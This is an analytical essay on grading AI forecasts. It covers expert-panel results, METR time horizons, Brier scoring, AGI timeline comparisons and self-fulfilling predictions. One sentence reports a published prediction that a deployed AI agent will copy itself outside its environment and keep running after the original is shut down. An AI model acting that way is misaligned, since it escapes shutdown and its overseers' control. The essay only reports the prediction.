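The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the eighth wave opened on 20 April. Three days before the wave closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Measured in doublings, almost nine tenths of the growth that the median expert expected by the end of the year had already happened. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an 8-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. If horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated, going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes less than six months.

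The forecasts for a Millennium problem are harder to grade. The question resolves to "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, credibly reports that a solution exists. If people and AI solved the problem together, a majority of five expert mathematicians must also agree that AI's part was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. If the question resolves to "yes" for 2030, the median forecast of 20% will have a Brier score of 0.64 on the 0-to-1 scale. A quarter of the experts gave 10% or less, and a quarter gave 50% or more. A "yes" would favour a forecast of 50% over one of 10% by 5 to 1.

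All four results came faster than the median expert expected, or nearly did, but this is partly due to the kind of question. The first three questions were about how high a record would be by some date, and a record can only rise. We can therefore learn that a forecast was too low years before that date, but we can't learn that it was too high until the date arrives. The results also aren't independent, since better reasoning models helped with all of them.

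The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't seem to have published official accuracy scores for the panel. Many newer forecasts will be hard to score. The Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth wave, from June and July 2026, in which most questions depend on how fast AI progresses by 2030. For example, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. At most one of these forecasts can be scored, because only one of the scenarios can happen.

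### A panelist scores himself

In October 2026, Todd graded his own forecasts. He had argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing AI companies' hype. He now thinks he underestimated the pace of progress. Of the article's informal predictions for the end of 2026, he counts about three as on track and three or four as too slow.

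He made his formal forecasts for the panel. Three of the five he lists were within his stated intervals, and two were much too low. One miss was LiveCodeBench Pro, where he forecast 23% by the end of 2026. He says AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. The Institute's figure is 33%, perhaps because the two figures come from different sets of problems, but both are above his forecast.

The other miss was FrontierMath. He says he forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. However, the panel's question asked about the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. If his 32% was really for the start of 2026, it was only eight points too low, though his forecast for 2030 was still far too slow.

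The three successes are less certain than the misses. He forecast a time horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about 5 to 9, which seemed on track in October. His median of $225 billion for leading AI companies' annual revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, and he says it is the only forecast on which he might have been too optimistic. Superforecasters expected $90 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic together by then, but the two companies had already reached $100 billion in July. The third success was the share of work done with AI's help.

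Three out of five would be about right if his intervals ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as the panel's usually do, because about half of the outcomes should then fall inside. If they were 80% intervals, he should have expected four inside, but a well-calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer about a quarter of the time. His record is too short to show whether his intervals were too narrow, but it suggests that his central forecasts for benchmarks were too low.

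One reason he gives is that in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Another is that he treated percentage points on benchmarks as equally hard to gain. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

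That rule breaks down at higher scores because a score of 60% can't double, although the odds of solving a problem still can. FrontierMath's best score rose from 19% in mid-April 2025 to 40% at the end of the year, which multiplied those odds by 2.8. The same growth over the next eight and a half months would have given about 65% in mid-September 2026. AI was at 94% that month, so even a forecaster who extrapolated the odds would have been far too low. This supports another of Todd's admissions, that he gave too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up further.

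He says he had corrected the first two mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards. His time-horizon forecast was bolder than the median expert's 3.4 hours, but the year wasn't over when he wrote.

He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027 for a different reason. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having new mathematical ideas. He also notes that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes result could take several years. If the Clay Institute hasn't reported a solution by the end of 2027, the panel's question for that date will resolve to "no", and his forecast will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.005 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the institute has reported one, his score will be 0.86.

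## When a timeline can be checked and compared

The expert panel and the six cases before it differ in who decides the outcome, how soon a forecast gets a score, and what happens when somebody revises it:

| Case | What people forecast | Who settles it | First score | Treatment of updates | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical tournament, 2011–2015 | World events, mostly within months | An independent evaluator | Within months | Average of daily scores | About 500 questions |
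| Metaculus's AGI questions | The date when one system meets four criteria | Metaculus | When a system meets them | Average over the question's scheduled life | None on AGI; 64 yes-or-no AI questions by 2023 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Catastrophes by 2100, advanced AI, benchmarks | The organisers | End of 2024 for the shortest questions | First and last forecasts, for long-run questions only | 38 of 172 questions by mid-2025 |
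| AI Impacts' surveys | Dates for human-level AI and 39 tasks | Nobody | No official score | A new sample each time | Far too slow on mathematics |
| Davidson's prior | AGI by 2036 | Nobody | When AGI arrives, or after 2036 | A formula lowers the chance after each failure | Five years without AGI |
| AI Futures Project | Automated AI research and AGI | The forecasters themselves | Within a year, for the pace of progress | New dates every few months, with reasons | One graded scenario; under 4% for a speed-up that METR then estimated |
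| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | AGI before 2100, benchmarks within a few years | For AGI, a majority of the panel | Start of 2026 for the shortest questions | The same people answer again | No official scores; far too slow on FrontierMath |

Six of the seven include forecasts of AGI or something close to it, and none of those forecasts has a score yet. Metaculus, the tournament's organisers and the expert panel have a procedure for deciding whether AGI has arrived. AI Impacts, Davidson and the AI Futures Project published definitions but appointed no judge, so people may still disagree about whether those events have happened, even after they have.

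### Comparing two timelines

Two of these cases seem to contradict each other flatly. The expert panel's published date for AGI is 2050, while the AI Futures Project's forecasters give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. A fair comparison needs one definition, one date of statement, one set of conditions and one form, such as the probability of arrival by a given year. These two forecasts differ on all four:

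| | Expert panel | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Most panelists agree that a commercial system meets the panel's definition | An AI matches or beats the best specialists in nearly all mental work (TED-AI) |
| Date of statement | April and May 2026 | November 2026 |
| Condition | Recognition before 2100 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Published form | Median year of 2050 | 35–65% before 2028 |
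| Probability by 2039 | About 20% | At least 35% |

The last row multiplies the two steps of the panel's answer to put both forecasts in the same form. The AI Futures forecasters gave no figure for 2039, but the probability of arrival can't fall as the deadline moves later, so their probability for 2039 must be at least 35%.

Comparing the two at the end of 2027 would be much harder, because the panel published no probabilities below 25%. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the panel's probability by then would be about 3%, while a lognormal distribution of waiting times fitted to its 25% and 50% points would give about 0.1%.

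The forecasts were stated six months apart, and METR's findings about Anthropic came out in between. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was about mid-2029 and Lifland's was about mid-2033. Both therefore gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2039, at about the time the panel's answers implied 20%. But the conditions on the April forecasts are less clear, because some of the project's forecasters allowed for a deliberate slowdown at the time and others didn't.

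In November they all assumed that there would be none, as Lifland and colleagues state. A reader can remove that condition with a probability of her own:

P(arrival) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival if slowdown).

Suppose she sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay TED-AI beyond 2039. The range of 35–65% then becomes 28–52%, still above the panel's 20%. She would have to put the chance of such a slowdown at 43% to bring even the bottom of the range down to 20%.

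The definitions are the hardest part to convert. TED-AI is a higher standard of ability than the panel's AGI, so anyone who expects TED-AI by some date should expect an AI with the abilities in the panel's definition by then too. But the panel also requires that the system is on sale, that it costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and that most panelists agree it is AGI. Sarma and colleagues, in a review for the policy research organisation RAND, distinguish the date when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the dates when people widely use it and when it measurably changes society. A TED-AI forecast is for the first of these dates, while a forecast of the panel's AGI is for a somewhat later stage.

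If the panelists expect recognition to come five years after the ability, their 20% by 2039 is equivalent to 20% by 2034 for the ability itself. They would have to expect a lag of 24 years to explain the whole gap between Lifland's April median and the panel's implied median of about 2057. Such a long lag is implausible for software that companies can sell over the internet, so most of the disagreement is probably real. But nobody asked the panelists about the lag, so the exact size of the disagreement is unknown.

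A probability for TED-AI can't be converted into one for Metaculus's general question, because neither probability limits the other. An AI could reach the TED-AI standard without ever assembling a model Ferrari, which is one of the question's four tests, or pass all four tests without reaching that standard.

These differences affect decisions too. Sarma and colleagues report that participants in 2024 wargames recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

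### "AGI 2027"

On 8 October 2026, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) introduced the ninth edition of an annual review of AI research and industry. *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) lists the review's nine forecasts for the next twelve months. One is that a deployed AI agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep operating after the original is shut down. The full text of the last forecast is "AGI 2027."

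State of AI Report (2026) requires every prediction to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares "AGI 2027" with the definitions that the expert panel and the AI Futures Project use, and observes that it has no threshold. The prediction was true before Benaich published it by the standard of OpenAI's president, who thought in September that AGI was already here, but it will almost certainly be false by the expert panel's. The deadline is also unclear, because the next edition should come out in the autumn of 2027, before the year ends.

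Like the others in the series, the prediction also lacks a probability. Benaich's team has graded 69 predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48% if only full hits count. If the team had meant a probability of about 48% each time, its Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale would be 0.25; if it had meant 90%, the score would be 0.43. The team points out that many of its predictions were about unlikely events, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. That defence is reasonable, but readers can't check it without stated probabilities.

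Someone other than the forecaster can define a vague prediction precisely enough to test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for Anthropic's loosely worded forecast of "powerful AI", and puts the chance that it comes true at around 6%. That estimate will get a Brier score of 0.004 if the forecast fails or 0.88 if it comes true. The score will apply only to Redwood's estimate, because Anthropic can still say that it meant something else.

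### The case for explicit numbers

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) argues that vague predictions protect people who turn out to be wrong. "Might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on context. Someone whose prediction fails can also say it nearly came true or will come true later. A probability with a deadline removes most of these excuses. If one side of a policy debate keeps getting worse scores than the other, it has to admit mistakes or explain them away, and the pressure to do so grows with each round.

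Tetlock and colleagues also suspect that people who expect to be scored make more careful claims, and that tournaments will bring opposing camps closer together. They suggest that the two sides of a dispute agree beforehand how much each possible result would change their minds. The study of AI-risk cruxes did almost exactly this, and found that the answer to even one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. The social pressure from being scored also depends on later rounds, which a forecast for 2100 doesn't have.

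The geopolitical tournament provides better evidence that exact numbers carry information. Rounding its forecasts made them less accurate, especially those of the superforecasters. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, tested this on 888,328 forecasts and found that the loss of accuracy didn't depend on extreme probabilities or short time horizons.

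But a long horizon in that tournament meant months, and we can only tell whether rounding loses information by scoring the rounded forecasts against outcomes. The finding is a good reason to write "30%" instead of "unlikely" in a forecast for next year, but it doesn't show that someone who says 37% for AGI by 2040 knows more than someone who says "about a third". The second digit probably means very little when rewording a question can move researchers' dates by decades.

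### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that forecasting works for geopolitics but deny that it works for human extinction caused by AI. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count similar events, as car insurers do. She can calculate from a theory, as scientists do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. Or she can point to her record on other questions. For extinction by AI there are no similar events and no reliable theory, which leaves only her record.

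Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good record wouldn't help, because exaggerating very small risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They call the second forecaster's exaggeration "empirically undetectable". If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, they calculate that the first forecaster would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

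This part of the argument fails because its two forecasters answer different questions, so nearly all the noise comes from which questions each one gets. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either score. Only about a thousand of those would have such low probabilities, so a tournament consisting only of rare events would need only about a thousand questions. Larger exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. If somebody says 1% for events with a one-in-a-million chance, 300 independent questions on which nothing happens favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

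Their other objection to track records is much stronger. A person could be excellent at forecasting earthquakes and bank failures and still be badly wrong about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a skilled election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. Her record on elections wouldn't convince anyone that she was right. More questions about ordinary rare events can't solve this problem.

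Narayanan and Kapoor also think the log score pushes forecasters to exaggerate. They argue that a forecaster who isn't sure whether a risk is 0.1% or 3% should choose the higher end, because the penalty for being too low can be enormous. But under a proper score such as the log score, she can expect to score best by reporting the average of the values she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she finds the two equally likely, she should say 1.55%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a note, but suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by a belief. For decisions, the average is the right number, because it is the chance of the event given everything she knows.

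Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument doesn't depend on scoring. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and "this forecaster is usually right" is a poor one when reasonable people disagree. One reader replied that uncertainty also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's own position, since they confidently reject restrictions on AI development in the same essay. The reply is partly right. If a restriction costs C and would prevent a loss of L, rejecting it on grounds of cost implies that the risk is below C/L. But the fact that every policy implies a number doesn't make anybody's number well founded. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, which reduces the need for a number but doesn't remove it.

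The objection applies less strongly to timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record on AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting further milestones, but they worry that forecasters water down the definition of AGI to make it easier to judge. Metaculus's crowd gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question judged parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% forecast but think it matters little for policy.

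### Short questions and long ones

Sarma and colleagues object directly to timelines, pointing out that no AGI forecast has ever resolved. (Language models drafted most of their review, which the researchers checked and revised.)

Some parts of a timeline can be scored early. If 2027 ends without TED-AI and without a deliberate slowdown, the result will favour a forecaster who put the chance of TED-AI by then at almost 0% over the AI Futures Project's forecasters, by between 1.5 and 2.9 to 1. That is much stronger evidence than an uneventful year provides about Davidson's priors. But early scoring works only for people who expect AGI soon. A forecaster who gives AGI a 3% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2057 will lose little if it hasn't arrived by 2028, and we will learn little from her score about her later dates.

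Milestone forecasts allow longer timelines to be tested earlier, but the milestones can be flawed. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. AI's discoveries in mathematics in 2026 make it unlikely that the later gains on FrontierMath were mostly an artefact. Still, a forecast about a benchmark is resolved by the score, regardless of how the developer achieved it.

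They also object that somebody can be well calibrated on short, precise questions and badly calibrated on long, vague ones. The tournament on existential risk found no correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs about risk, so we can't use its results to decide whose long-run beliefs to trust. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has evidence on whether superforecasters' skill at forecasting or AI researchers' knowledge of AI matters more for AGI.

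There is now some evidence about short-run forecasts. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress the most, and that AI experts had done better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Superforecasters' skill at forecasting geopolitics therefore didn't fully carry over even to short-run questions about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised giving forecasting experts more weight than AI experts on extinction risk, but doing the same on the pace of AI progress would have been a mistake so far.

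### Long-range forecasts outside AI

Some forecasts in other fields are old enough to check. Tetlock and colleagues describe Tetlock's 2005 study of about 29,000 predictions by 284 political experts, who had difficulty beating even simple statistical models. Experts who disliked ambiguity were especially likely to overstate how far their longer-range forecasts in their own field had beaten chance. But the study had no public winners or losers, so the experts had less reason to try hard than the volunteers in later tournaments.

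*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock and three colleagues, 2023) covers a much longer horizon. In 1988 and 1997, experts gave probabilities for the spread of nuclear weapons and for changes to national borders over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. As the horizon grew, accuracy fell faster on the topics where expertise had given no advantage in the short run.

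This is the best available reply to the objection about long questions, because it suggests that an advantage on short questions in a field is evidence of an advantage on long ones in the *same* field. If that holds for AI, the AI experts' better short-run record is a reason to give their timelines more weight than the superforecasters'.

But it is a weak reply, because the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Someone who expects few new nuclear powers and few new borders will usually do well, but expecting little change has been the typical mistake about AI. Two topics are also too few to establish a general rule. The study makes it harder to dismiss every 25-year forecast as guesswork, but it doesn't show how accurate a 25-year forecast of AI is likely to be.

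### Forecasts that change what they predict

Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasts can affect what they predict. Their example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. Chip companies began to plan around it, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Optimistic AI forecasts may likewise attract money and talent, while alarming ones may lead to regulation.

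This creates a problem for scoring. Suppose an influential forecaster states a probability r for AGI by 2035, and the investment that follows makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.5r. The only accurate forecast is 40%, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Her expected Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale, however, is

(0.2 + 0.5r)(1 − r)² + (0.8 − 0.5r)r² = 0.2 + 0.1r.

A lower Brier score is better, so she does best by saying 0%, even though she knows that the true probability would then be 20%. Saying 0% discourages investment, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, but in this case it does.

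Sometimes no forecast can be accurate, because the forecast itself changes the chance of the event. Suppose a government will restrict AI if a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 30% or more, and that the true chance is 10% with the restriction and 40% without it. Any forecast of 30% or more then lowers the chance to 10%, and any forecast below 30% leaves it at 40%.

She can solve this by giving two forecasts, 40% without the restriction and 10% with it. Both remain accurate after she publishes them, and the government can use them to see what the restriction would achieve. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for that practical reason. However, only one of the two forecasts can ever be scored. The AI Futures Project accepted the same limitation when it decided to assume no deliberate slowdown.

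Conditional forecasts don't help when the forecast itself changes people's behaviour. How much this matters depends on who makes the forecast. One Metaculus user has almost no influence on AI companies, whereas the head of an AI company is predicting something the company is also trying to build. Sarma and colleagues don't estimate the size of the effect for AI, and it would be hard to measure.

### Using forecasts to build scenarios

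Given these problems, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around one date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because the war is plausible and would matter enormously. Governments would likewise prepare for several AI futures, including one in which AGI arrives early. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing and investment fairly robust signals, and specific dates weak ones. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) also encourages policymakers to use tools other than probabilities when they have little evidence.

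Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government shouldn't wait for forecasters to agree. But if it has ten scenarios and money for three programmes, it still has to choose, and calling a scenario "plausible" is already a rough judgment of probability. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a Metaculus employee, treats probabilities and scenario planning as complementary, which seems more sensible than choosing between them.

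Sarma and colleagues also give some weight to surveys, prediction markets and models all having moved towards earlier dates, and describe these methods as independent. The methods are only partly independent, because the people behind them read the same news and often each other's forecasts. Elsewhere in the review, Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

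Their most useful suggestion is to choose *triggers* in advance, meaning observable events that would force planners to reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research. Triggers work better if planners also write down beforehand how likely each one is and what they will believe if it happens and if it doesn't, as the participants in the study of AI-risk cruxes did. Others can then check whether the planners changed their minds by as much as they said they would.
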